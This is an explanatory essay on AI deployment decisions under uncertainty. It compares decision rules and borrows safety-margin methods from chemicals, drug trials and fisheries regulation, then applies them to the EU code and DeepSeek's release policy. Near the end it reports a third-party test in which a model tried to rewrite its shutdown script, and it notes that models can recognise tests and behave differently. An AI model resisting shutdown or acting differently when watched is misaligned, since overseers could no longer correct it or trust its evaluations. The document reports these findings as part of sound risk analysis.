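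The level falls because the possible harm grows while the possible benefit stays the same. If the benefit could also be much larger than expected, so that the best result of full deployment is 110 and the worst is −120, the formula gives 110/230, or 0.48. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, likewise find that the share moves towards one half as the possible results spread further apart in both directions. Under this rule, an unknown harm therefore justifies a very low level only if the developer also has grounds to believe that the harm could be far larger than the benefit.

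The running example treats the result of withholding as known, although withholding can also leave flaws unrepaired. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a version of the formula for two uncertain treatments:

share = M ÷ (M + N)

M is the largest amount by which deployment could turn out better than withholding, and N is the largest amount by which withholding could turn out better. If withholding could cause a loss of anywhere from 0 to 5, M is 15 and N is 20, so the deployment level rises from 0.33 to 0.43. Maximin still gives zero deployment, because the worst loss from withholding is 5 and the worst loss from deploying is 20. If withholding could cause a loss greater than 20, maximin would switch to full deployment.

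All of this assumes that each unit of loss matters equally. People may mind a loss more when it leaves them with little, which Manski represents by taking the logarithm of the total. If society starts with 25 units, full deployment leaves it with 35 or 5, and minimax regret permits a deployment level of 0.26 instead of 0.33. If society starts with 100, it permits 0.31. Maximin permits the same level as before because the logarithm doesn't change how outcomes rank.

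The expected-value rule's recommendation changes more. With a starting total of 25 and a 20% probability of the harmful case, the best level of deployment is one half instead of full. Full deployment is best only if that probability is below about 7%. An expected-value calculation can therefore support partial deployment when the possible loss is large compared with what society has, but it still never supports deployment when the probability of the harmful case is above one in three.

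### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An enormous harm may have little effect on an expected value if it is improbable enough. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed how this reasoning can fail in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His argument starts from how hard it is to learn about extreme events from a limited record.

On a normal curve, the probability of an event falls very quickly as the event becomes more extreme. If changes in living standards follow such a curve but an analyst has to estimate its width from data, allowing for error in the estimate produces a distribution with "fat tails", on which the probability falls much more slowly. Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people as they become poorer. As disasters get worse, the value of an extra unit then rises faster than their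 probability falls, so the expected value of a unit saved for the future has no upper limit unless the analyst assumes a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

The assumed limit then largely determines the answer. Weitzman set the limit using a figure for the value of civilisation, modelled on the sums people accept in exchange for a higher risk of death. Nobody has data that could settle what this figure should be. If it is 1,000 times consumption per person, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, the share falls to about 33%.

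A similar problem could affect a deployment decision. Suppose that full deployment has a benefit of 10, but also a one in 10 chance of causing a harm of 30, a one in 100 chance of causing 300, a one in 1,000 chance of causing 3,000, and so on. Each step adds 3 to the expected harm. An analyst who stops after three steps gets 9 and recommends full deployment. An analyst who includes a fourth, a one in 10,000 chance of causing 30,000, gets 12 and recommends none. The expected-value rule is then as sensitive as b/D to the largest harm the analyst includes.

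Weitzman's critics disputed the assumptions behind the theorem. William Nordhaus objected that it requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to become infinite as consumption approaches zero, which would justify paying almost anything to avoid very remote risks. Robert Pindyck argued that fat tails lose their special importance if that value has a limit. Weitzman had conceded in the original paper that such a limit makes the result finite, but argued that the result would still be very large and would depend on a limit nobody can justify. Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the theorem's details. The critics are right that the theorem doesn't prove that society should pay any price for safety, but the result is still sensitive to an arbitrary limit.

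Weitzman also recognised that the theorem doesn't apply when the total damage has a limit known in advance. It therefore fits most cybercrime poorly, because cybercrime can be very costly but seldom threatens more than a small part of what a society has. It fits an engineered pandemic better. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, although climate change worried him more. He also asked whether applying the theorem literally would stop all progress, and noted that proposed remedies can have fat tails too.

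### How the harm response changes the answer

So far the harm has been proportional to the deployment level. Suppose instead that, in the harmful case, any deployment causes the full harm of 30. At x = 0 the largest regret is still 10, but at any higher level it is 30 − 10x, which is at least 20, so minimax regret also gives a deployment level of zero. A small pilot is a particularly bad choice because it takes the whole risk for a small part of the benefit.

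If the harm is 30x², it starts slowly and then accelerates. The net result in the harmful case is 10x − 30x², which is highest at x = 1/6, where it is a gain of 0.83. Regret in that case is 0.83 − 10x + 30x². Setting this equal to the regret in the harmless case gives

0.83 − 10x + 30x² = 10 − 10x, so x² ≈ 0.306 and x ≈ 0.55

The table compares five possible responses. The expected-value columns use two different probabilities of the harmful case.

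| Harm in the harmful case | Maximin | Expected value, q = 1/4 | Expected value, q = 1/2 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at any level above zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30√x (rises fast, then flattens) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 30x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| None up to x = 0.2, then a steady rise to 30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 30x² (accelerates) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Maximin allows some deployment in the last two rows because a low level of deployment is sure to produce a gain. The last row is also the only one in which the expected-value rule allows less than full deployment at a probability of one in four. When harm accelerates, the last users to gain access add the most harm.

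Sharing a model's weights is the closest AI example to the first row. If a developer gives the weights to a few outside groups and one copy leaks, the harm may be much the same as if the developer had published them. Harm may rise fast and then flatten if it comes from a few determined groups that would get accounts soon after even a limited launch. Harm from fraud by many unconnected users is probably close to proportional to deployment. Good vetting can create a range in which deployment does almost no harm. Harm could accelerate if attacks overwhelm a shared defence, such as a national response team that can handle ten serious break-ins a week but not thirty.

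An engineered pandemic is harder to classify. If each new user has a tiny and independent chance of causing one, the expected harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of users. If the danger comes from one capable group that is sure to get access early, the first row describes the risk better.

A developer will often be unsure which row applies. If it thinks the harm could be proportional to deployment or triggered in full by any deployment, minimax regret again allows zero deployment. One far-fetched case can therefore determine the result, so this rule, like maximin, depends on a sensible standard for which harms are plausible enough to include.

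The benefit may not be proportional to deployment either, because the first well-chosen defenders may bring much more benefit than later users. If the benefit is 10√x and the harm is 0 or 30x, minimax regret allows x = 0.31, which is close to the original answer, but the largest regret falls from 6.7 to 4.5. Maximin now allows an x of about 0.03, because the first few users bring enough benefit to outweigh even the worst harm. A small programme for defenders can therefore be better than no release under each of these rules.

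### Brainard's case for doing less

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that when a policymaker knows roughly what a policy does but not how strongly, the best policy can differ greatly from what would be best if the strength of the effect were known. Economists mostly apply this result to central banks, which can't be sure how much a change in interest rates will affect the economy.

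Suppose that a policy setting x has an effect of a · x and that the policymaker wants an effect of T. The strength a has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The policymaker wants to make the average squared miss as small as possible:

average squared miss = (mx − T)² + s²x²

The second term grows with x, because a stronger policy also magnifies the uncertainty about its effect. The best setting is

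x = mT ÷ (m² + s²) = (T/m) · 1/(1 + v²), where v = s/m

If the strength were certain to equal its average, the best choice would be T/m. The policymaker should choose half of T/m if v = 1, and a fifth of T/m if v = 2.

This requires a target that the policymaker can overshoot, and most deployment decisions don't have one. A programme to find software flaws might. Suppose a software project's maintainers can handle 1,000 reports a month, and each organisation with access to the model finds 20 flaws a month on average. Too few reports would leave flaws undiscovered, while too many would overwhelm the maintainers. If the number of flaws per organisation were certain, the developer should admit 50 organisations. If v = 1 it should admit 25, and if v = 2 it should admit 10. The best number keeps falling as v rises but never reaches zero.

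The central banker Alan Blinder's summary of the approach was to work out the best policy as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less", according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999). Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that it does not always hold. If the policymaker is unsure only about outside events, and not about how strongly the policy works, uncertainty doesn't reduce the best setting. The policymaker may even need to do more than under certainty if the policy tends to work best when conditions are worst, or if nobody knows how quickly a problem will grow when left alone.

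*The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) shows that a higher average strength calls for a weaker policy if v is below 1 and a stronger one if v is above 1. Suppose that s is 40 in the flaw-finding programme. If the average number of flaws each organisation finds rises from 20 to 30, the best number of organisations rises from 10 to 12. Fewer organisations would now be needed to find the same number of flaws, but the uncertainty is also smaller relative to the average, and this second effect is larger.

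For AI, the larger difficulty is deciding which policy to scale back, because Brainard's formula doesn't determine whether deployment or a limit on it should count as doing nothing. If deployment is the policy with an uncertain effect, his result favours less of it. But a limit on deployment also has an uncertain effect, and the same reasoning would favour a milder limit.

Williams (2013) writes in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* that "uncertainty does not imply inaction", and recommends that policymakers with several tools use the most predictable one as fully as possible before turning to others. A developer that understands how vetted security teams use its model could therefore expand their access as far as possible before admitting anonymous users.

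### Weaknesses of each rule

The main fault of maximin is that evidence may never change how much deployment it allows. If years of research reduced the probability of the harmful case from 50% to 0.1% without ruling it out, maximin would still allow none. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this reason in 1951 (Manski, 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). Maximin is easier to defend under the conditions that philosophers have proposed for it: the worst case is intolerable, and the cautious option gives up little.

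The simple form of minimax regret has the same fault. It would still permit one third after all that research, because the best and worst results haven't changed. Statisticians avoid this by choosing in advance how the level should depend on the data, then judging that plan by its average regret over many possible samples. Manski notes that in an ordinary trial with two equal groups, this method comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. Maximin, even when applied this way, can lead to a choice that doesn't depend on the trial's results.

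Trials are less decisive if the participants differ from the people who would be affected. Kitagawa and colleagues study a version of minimax regret that penalises large regrets more heavily. If a trial with representative participants favours a treatment by one standard error, their formula assigns that treatment to about 92% of people. The share is smaller if the effect in the wider population could differ from the effect in the trial. Uplift trials that test novices have this problem when the likely attackers are experts.

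Minimax regret also depends on which options the developer lists, a fault that the statistician Herman Chernoff identified in 1954. Suppose the developer in the running example could also publish the model's weights, for a gain of 25 if the model is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Regret in the harmless case becomes 25 − 10x, because the best possible result is now 25. Regret in the harmful case is still 20x. The permitted level, where the two are equal, rises from one third to five sixths. The developer doesn't publish the weights, because that option has a largest regret of 30, but listing it permits a much wider release.

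The economist Amartya Sen replied to such objections that breaking an abstract rule of consistency isn't enough to discredit a method, because the context matters. Manski adds that minimax regret need not lead to a choice that is worse than another in every case. These replies are reasonable when a planner lists the options honestly, but they are less reassuring when a company lists its own options and profits from a wider release. A regulator that used minimax regret would have to set the list of options itself.

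Expected value avoids both faults, because its result changes with the evidence and adding an option doesn't change how the others compare. But it requires a probability, and for an unmeasured response experts' estimates may range from 1% to 50%. Manski notes that Bayesians have proposed standard probabilities for people who can't defend one of their own, but they disagree on which to use, and the choice affects the decision.

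Minimax regret limits the loss from trusting the wrong expert. If the true probability of harm is 1%, deploying at one third gives an expected gain of 3.2, compared with 9.7 at full deployment. If it is 50%, deploying at one third gives an expected loss of 1.7, compared with zero for withholding and a loss of 5 for full deployment. Deploying at one third is not the best choice at either probability, but it avoids the larger mistakes of withholding at 1% and deploying fully at 50%.

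Manski sees a political advantage too, because people need to agree only on which results are possible, not on how likely they are. That agreement may also be hard to reach for AI. Someone who thinks the largest possible harm is 30 would permit one third of full deployment, while someone who thinks it is 30,000 would permit 1/3,000. Still, the permitted share changes gradually with the estimate, whereas a rule based on expected value can switch from full deployment to none.

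All three rules assume that the decision-maker can list the possible cases. Manski acknowledges in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theory doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. When each option does better than the others in some case, decision theory also can't show that one choice is optimal and can only offer reasonable ways to choose.

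### Whether a share of users is a sensible unit

Manski illustrates the case for splitting with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who is not treated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Giving everyone the same treatment would save either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population would be certain to save half.

Some people object that splitting treats equals unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of getting the right treatment, even though people end up with different ones. Democracies already accept this kind of equality in jury selection, random tax audits and military draft lotteries. Splitting also lets the decision-maker learn from the results, but this is a reason to split only if they can choose again later.

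Access to an AI model differs from treatment for x-pox because the harm falls mostly on people other than the user. A lottery would be fair to applicants, giving each the same chance to use the model, but that fairness would not extend to victims of an attack, who might never have applied. Manski recognises a similar limit with carbon emissions, where a government could apply different rules to different households but could not confine the effects to them. The b/D formula still works if total harm is proportional to the number of users, whoever suffers it.

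A lottery would also be wasteful if the developer can tell applicants apart, because it would admit attackers as readily as hospital security teams. Vetting can reduce the harm without giving up much benefit. Manski's argument for splitting applies to people whom the planner can't distinguish, so a lottery makes more sense after vetting, for instance among equally qualified small hospitals when the developer can support only some of them. That would be fairer than choosing those with the best connections.

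Limiting the share of users one company admits may also do little to restrict access when several companies have equivalent models. If five companies each admitted a random third of applicants, someone who applied to all five would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Even within one company, "a third" could refer to users, requests or permissions. Limiting everyone to a third of their normal requests might reduce large-scale fraud, but it wouldn't do much to stop an attacker who needs only a few answers.

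Giving everyone a restricted version is often a better compromise. Suppose that a filter in the running example removes 80% of the possible harm and 20% of the benefit. Releasing the filtered model to everyone then yields a gain of 8 if the model is harmless and 2 if it is harmful. Under maximin, this is better than withholding the model. Under minimax regret, about one user in twelve gets the unfiltered model and the rest get the filtered one, much like a public release with a separate tier for some users. Maximising expected value means releasing the unfiltered model to everyone only if the probability that it is harmful is below about 8%.

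## Safety margins for unknown responses in medicine, chemicals, fisheries and AI

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and fisheries have long set limits without knowing how people or fish stocks will respond. They seldom use maximin or minimax regret. Most of their methods start from a level at which somebody has seen an effect, or looked for one and found none, and then divide it:

permitted level = reference level ÷ safety factor

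The safety margin is the gap between the two levels. The factor is larger when the evidence is weaker, which lowers the limit, but usually not to zero.

### Reference doses for chemicals

In 1954 two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed limiting people's intake of a food additive to a hundredth of the dose that had not harmed animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later developed this idea into the reference dose, an estimate of how much of a substance a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The EPA intends the estimate to protect sensitive groups too, and describes it as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

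Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which the treated animals show no more harm than untreated ones. They then divide that dose by an uncertainty factor, commonly 10, for each gap in the evidence. Suppose that rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a new solvent per kilogram of body weight a day:

| Gap in the evidence | Factor | Dose (mg per kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
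| Highest dose without observed harm in rats | none | 50 |
| People may be more sensitive than rats | 10 | 5 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 | 0.5 |
| Nobody has studied effects on reproduction | 10 | 0.05 |

A person weighing 70 kilograms could then take in 3.5 milligrams a day. The EPA can add further factors if the animal study was short or if even the lowest dose tested caused harm.

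Better data can reduce a factor. The World Health Organization splits the species factor of 10 into 4 for differences in how bodies absorb and remove a substance and 2.5 for differences in how tissues react to it. If the solvent's maker showed that people and rats absorb and remove it equally well, the 4 would become 1 and the reference dose would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. Companies that want a higher limit therefore have a reason to collect more data.

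Uncertainty factors can make up for only so much missing knowledge. In 2002 an EPA review recommended capping the total factor at 3,000 and setting no reference dose for a substance that needs the full factor of 10 for four or more gaps. The EPA also has no reference dose for lead, because some effects on children occur at such low levels that the agency can't identify a safe threshold.

A small study can lead to a higher reference level, and so a higher permitted dose, than a large one, because it is more likely to miss harm. If a dose harms 10% of animals, the chance that no animal is harmed is 35% in a group of ten and about 0.5% in a group of 50. Many toxicologists now prefer the benchmark dose, which avoids this problem. They fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that would raise the rate of harm by a set amount, often 10 percentage points, and use the lower end of the confidence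 interval for that dose. With this method, a small study usually produces a stricter limit.

### Substances that nobody has tested

Food contains traces of thousands of substances, such as residues from packaging, that nobody has tested on animals. The threshold of toxicological concern permits a small exposure to such a substance, based on tests of other substances with similar chemical structures.

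The standard thresholds come from a 1996 study by Ian Munro and colleagues. They collected animal results for 613 substances and sorted the substances by chemical structure into three classes of expected toxicity. For each class, they took the no-effect dose that only 5% of the substances fell below and divided it by 100. For a 60-kilogram person, the resulting thresholds were 1,800 micrograms a day for the class expected to be least toxic, 540 for the middle class and 90 for the class expected to be most toxic.

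Suppose an untested substance in the most toxic class leaks from a wrapper, and a person takes in 20 micrograms of it a day. Regulators could accept that without an animal study because the threshold for that class is 90 micrograms a day. If the substance's structure suggested that it might damage DNA, they would apply a threshold of 0.15 micrograms, which is 600 times lower, and the wrapper would fail.

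The method permits exposure to an untested substance only because scientists have tested many similar ones, but the threshold for the middle toxicity class was based on just 28 substances. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) excludes several groups from the method, including some very potent carcinogens, metals, and substances that build up in the body. For these, a threshold based on other chemicals could be far too high.

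A comparable threshold for AI would need a large set of released models whose harm had been measured, and a way to group new models with them before release. Neither exists. The models that developers most want to limit would also be hard to group with earlier ones, because they differ from them in the very ability that causes concern.

### The TGN1412 trial and the lowest active dose

A large margin below a safe animal dose failed badly in London in March 2006, when the German company TeGenero first tested TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, in people. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance, that dose converts to about 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans, and dividing by 10 for safety gives a starting dose of 1.6. TeGenero started at 0.1, which was 500 times lower than the monkey dose.

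Six healthy men received the drug, about ten minutes apart, and two received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, all six who received the drug had a violent immune reaction, and their organs then began to fail. All survived with intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues, at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, reported that the monkeys used to test the drug lack its target on a type of immune cell that reacts to the drug in people. The monkeys could not have shown the reaction at any dose, so their safe dose was almost no guide to the human one.

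A British inquiry led by the scientist Gordon Duff recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, known as the minimal anticipated biological effect level. European guidance adopted this approach in 2007. Researchers estimate the level from all the relevant evidence, including tests on human cells and the share of the drug's targets that a dose would occupy. If the estimate is lower than the dose derived from animal studies, the trial should generally start from the lower one.

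The share of targets occupied, f, depends on the drug's concentration, C, and on K, the concentration that would occupy half of them:

f = C ÷ (C + K), so C = K · f/(1 − f)

The inquiry estimated that the volunteers' dose would have occupied about 90% of the targets. Occupying only 10% requires a concentration 81 times lower, because the ratio of occupied to unoccupied targets must fall from 9 to 1/9. If concentration is proportional to dose, the starting dose would have been about 0.0012 milligrams per kilogram. Researchers later gave the same antibody, under another name, to new volunteers at a starting dose 1,000 times lower than in 2006. They raised the dose gradually, and no similar reaction occurred.

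This approach can leave ill participants undertreated. FDA scientists who reviewed immune-activating cancer drugs in 2016 concluded that many trials could have started at higher doses with acceptable side effects. Some patients with advanced cancer received too little to help them because the starting doses were so low.

Most tests of harm from AI also rely on a stand-in, such as a novice in place of a skilled attacker or an undefended network in place of a defended one. If the stand-in lacks what would cause the harm, no safety factor applied to the test result gives reliable protection. A developer could instead estimate, as in the European guidance, the smallest deployment at which the model could make any difference. That might be thousands of users for fraud but one capable group for a biological weapon, which leaves hardly any room for a margin below it.

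### Catch limits for poorly known stocks

Fisheries managers can't count the fish, and the stock changes every year. The 1995 United Nations treaty on fish stocks requires countries to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which sets limits off the American west coast, turns that principle into a formula for bottom-dwelling fish:

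catch limit = best estimate of the overfishing level × e^(zσ)

Here σ measures the uncertainty about the overfishing level, and z is a negative number that depends on the accepted probability of overfishing. The council's baseline values of σ are 0.5 for well-studied stocks, 1 for those with less data and 2 for those with very little. For a best estimate of 1,000 tonnes, the formula gives these limits in tonnes. The last column is an illustration that the council does not use:

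| Knowledge of the stock | 45% chance of overfishing accepted | 40% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (σ = 0.5) | 939 | 881 | 213 |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 882 | 776 | 45 |
| Poor (σ = 2) | 778 | 603 | 2 |

When data are poor and managers accept a 40% risk of overfishing, they reduce the catch by only two-fifths to allow for the uncertainty. They can tolerate that risk because they can usually lower the limit the next year and let the stock recover. If they had to make overfishing nearly impossible with the same data, they would have to close the fishery almost entirely. Much of a safety margin therefore depends on how often the decision-maker is willing to be wrong, which cannot be determined by studying the stock.

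Some stocks lack even an estimate of the overfishing level. From 2012 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments, adjusted the catch for many of these by the recent trend in survey results. It limited any change to 20% and took off a further 20% if nobody knew whether the stock was healthy. If surveys suggested that a stock of unknown health with a catch of 1,000 tonnes had grown by half, the limit would hold the increase to 1,200 tonnes, and the further cut would bring the advised catch down to 960. ICES has since replaced this rule for many stocks, after testing alternatives on simulated fish populations. Scientists can use such simulations to find out that a margin is too small before anyone applies it at sea.

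CCAMLR, the commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, bases catch limits for new fisheries on what managers need to learn. Under its rules, an exploratory fishery should expand no faster than managers gather the information they need to manage it. CCAMLR's scientists write a plan for the data they need, and the commission sets a catch limit not substantially above what is necessary to collect them. Boats fishing for toothfish must tag and release some of their catch, so that scientists can estimate the stock from the tagged fish that are caught again. The fishery counts as exploratory until the information is sufficient. Banning all catch would be safer for the fish in the short run, but managers would not get the data they need from fishing.

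CCAMLR has also applied a second limit to krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. Its calculations for the south-west Atlantic supported a catch of 5.61 million tonnes a year, but it capped the total at 620,000 tonnes, about 11% of that figure, until members could agree how to spread the catch across smaller areas. The commission had an estimate for krill as a whole but not for the effect of concentrated fishing on local predators, so it set the cap at the sum of the largest catches already taken in each area.

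A limit of this kind protects a stock only if fishing crews obey it. In the late 1990s, illegal catches of Patagonian toothfish in the Indian Ocean part of the commission's waters exceeded legal catches.

### Zero tolerance under the Delaney Clause

The United States took a stricter approach to food additives that cause cancer. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bars the FDA from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals when they eat it. The ban applies regardless of the dose or the size of the risk, so the FDA doesn't set a reference level or apply a safety factor.

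The rule is easy to apply, and a company can't weaken it with a favourable risk estimate. It was also reasonable in 1958, because scientists then had little basis for naming a safe dose of a carcinogen. But it doesn't allow for anything they learn later. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a similar clause for colourings prevented the FDA from approving Orange No. 17, although the agency put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for Red No. 3 in food because it had caused cancer in male rats, through a hormonal process that the agency said does not occur in people.

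Banning a small risk can leave a larger one in place. The National Research Council found in 1987 that the Delaney Clause, which banned cancer-causing additives in food, could keep new pesticides with a slight cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a reasonable certainty of no harm instead. It also required an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children, unless reliable data supported a different margin.

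### Whether stacked factors are too cautious

One criticism of uncertainty factors is that the number 10 is arbitrary. It is suspiciously round, and Lehman and Fitzhugh had only rough evidence for their factor of 100. But in 1983 Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara reviewed data on differences between species and between individuals, and found broad support for factors of about 10. The evidence shows that the number isn't entirely arbitrary, though it doesn't show that 10 is better than 8 or 15.

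The other complaint is that multiplying several cautious factors makes the total excessive. Suppose the typical true ratio for each of three gaps is 1, and the ratio is below 10 for 95% of substances. If the gaps are independent and the ratios follow a lognormal curve, the product of all three is below 54 for 95% of substances. The usual total of 1,000, from multiplying three factors of 10, covers 99.8%. A regulator aiming for 95% protection would then set limits about 18 times too low.

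That calculation depends on having identified the gaps correctly. Olwenn Martin and colleagues argued in 2013 that the standard factors are not worst-case values, since some known differences exceed them, and that they include no allowance for the combined effect of many chemicals. New evidence can also overturn a limit that looked cautious. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary limit for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, by dividing a reference dose by 150. In 2023, after studies of effects on the immune system in mice, it lowered the limit by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one.

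Stacked factors are therefore probably too strict for many substances whose main effects scientists have already studied. They protect much less against an effect that nobody has looked for, because the reference dose doesn't account for it. TGN1412 was an extreme case of this, and most harms from a new AI capability are more like its effects than those of a well-studied solvent.

### The safety margin in the European code

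The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, already requires a safety margin. Signatories must sort each severe risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). They must then include a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

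The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the risk itself, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may improve after testing, testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, and users may get around the safeguards. Toxicologists cover similar gaps with separate numerical factors, but the code sets no default number for any of these and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Companies may also express a risk in words, such as "moderate", which cannot be divided by a safety factor such as ten.

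A company could still set a numerical safety margin for capability. Suppose its next tier begins when a model completes a simulated attack in 50% of attempts, and the new model succeeds in 20%. If better tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points after testing, and later updates have added up to 10, the company should plan for 45%. This model stays below the threshold, but one that scored 30% would not. Adding points like this is crude, and it covers only the gap between measured and true ability, not how much harm would follow at 50%.

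The code makes the reasoning easier to check by requiring signatories to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the margin, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead, for instance by restricting access or adding safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. They can revise their framework later, but must record what they changed and why.

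### DeepSeek's conditions for public downloads

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy with a safety margin for deciding whether to let anyone download a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now approves online access and downloads separately. It assigns each model a level in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

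| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

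Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) defines DeepSeek's safety margin as the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek has not quantified either. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell how wide the margin is.

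The policy is stronger on testing. Downloaded models don't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company will test every candidate for download without them. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that in these tests the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters and 40% without. Testing only with the filters would have understated the rate for downloaded copies by a factor of more than three.

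Testing the bare model doesn't cover everything that happens after a download, since users can retrain it or connect it to better tools. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's policy treats risk as depending not only on a model's ability but also on how it tends to behave, what resources it can reach and where people deploy it. However, the policy's levels compare only ability.

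For L1, a marginal-risk comparison replaces the safety margin. American regulators clear many medical devices in a similar way, by comparing a new device with one already on the market. DePuy got an artificial hip cleared through a chain of such comparisons going back decades, then recalled it in 2010 because too many of the implants failed early. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but nobody had tested the hip itself in a clinical trial before its release.

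DeepSeek's reference can move in the same way. A rival's release or DeepSeek's own L2 release can raise it, though an L1 release can't. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and a rival publishes one that scores 75. A model that scores 70 then drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is as capable as before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a related problem in 1995. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so missed the long decline.

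### What an AI margin could be measured in

A dose has a true zero, and a tenth of a dose contains a tenth of the substance, but test scores don't measure danger on such a scale. A model that solves 8% of hacking exercises is not necessarily a tenth as dangerous as one that solves 80%. It may be harmless, or it may solve the few exercises that matter most to criminals.

The effort behind an attack is a better unit because it can be divided. Suppose likely attackers could spend $10,000 on a target. If expert testers spend $100,000 and still can't get a working attack from the model, the developer has a tenfold margin. The developer would have to estimate the attackers' budgets, and the margin would shrink as computing became cheaper. If the cost of the same work halved every six months, a tenfold margin would disappear in about 20 months. The developer should therefore give the margin an expiry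 date.

A safety margin can also be measured in time. Under the European code, companies should estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A developer could require at least six months between a model's release and the date when it expects the model's users to be able to cross the next threshold. Like a margin measured in effort, this one measures distance from a capability rather than from a harm.

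In AI deployment, the closest equivalent to a dose is the number of users, but a record of safe use is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 vetted users caused no harm, the true share of harmful users could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a million users would include 3,000 harmful ones. The share could be higher still, because the newcomers are unlikely to be as trustworthy as the vetted group.

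Expected harm is the unit that matters most, but it can't be usefully estimated when the response hasn't been measured. The earlier calculation for biological attacks, which used invented assumptions, produced figures that differed by a factor of 10,000. The highest was 100 times the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so a developer that started from the midpoint would need a safety factor of 100 to reach the top of the range and a larger one to leave any margin beyond it. If the range might be wrong, no particular factor is guaranteed to be enough.

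### What the older methods have that AI lacks

Safety factors work for chemicals partly because a smaller dose usually does less damage. Similarly, when a model runs on the developer's own servers, restricting access may reduce the harm from crimes such as fraud. But a developer can't offer a tenth of a model's weights for public download, so a safety margin can only be used to decide whether to publish them at all.

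Toxicologists can also use animals to produce and observe the harm they are worried about, while AI researchers have to rely on substitute tasks and practice networks.

An AI model can become more harmful after release as people find better ways to use it, whereas a solvent's toxicity doesn't change after testing. Some models can also recognise tests, and so could behave differently during them. Because the harm can change, AI is closer to fishing, where managers revise limits as stocks and fleets change. Unlike fish, however, people attacking a model can share methods for getting around its safeguards.

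Some precautions are easier to take with AI than with medicines. Testers can run the same model thousands of times without injuring anyone, and a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within minutes, while doctors can't remove an antibody once they have injected it.

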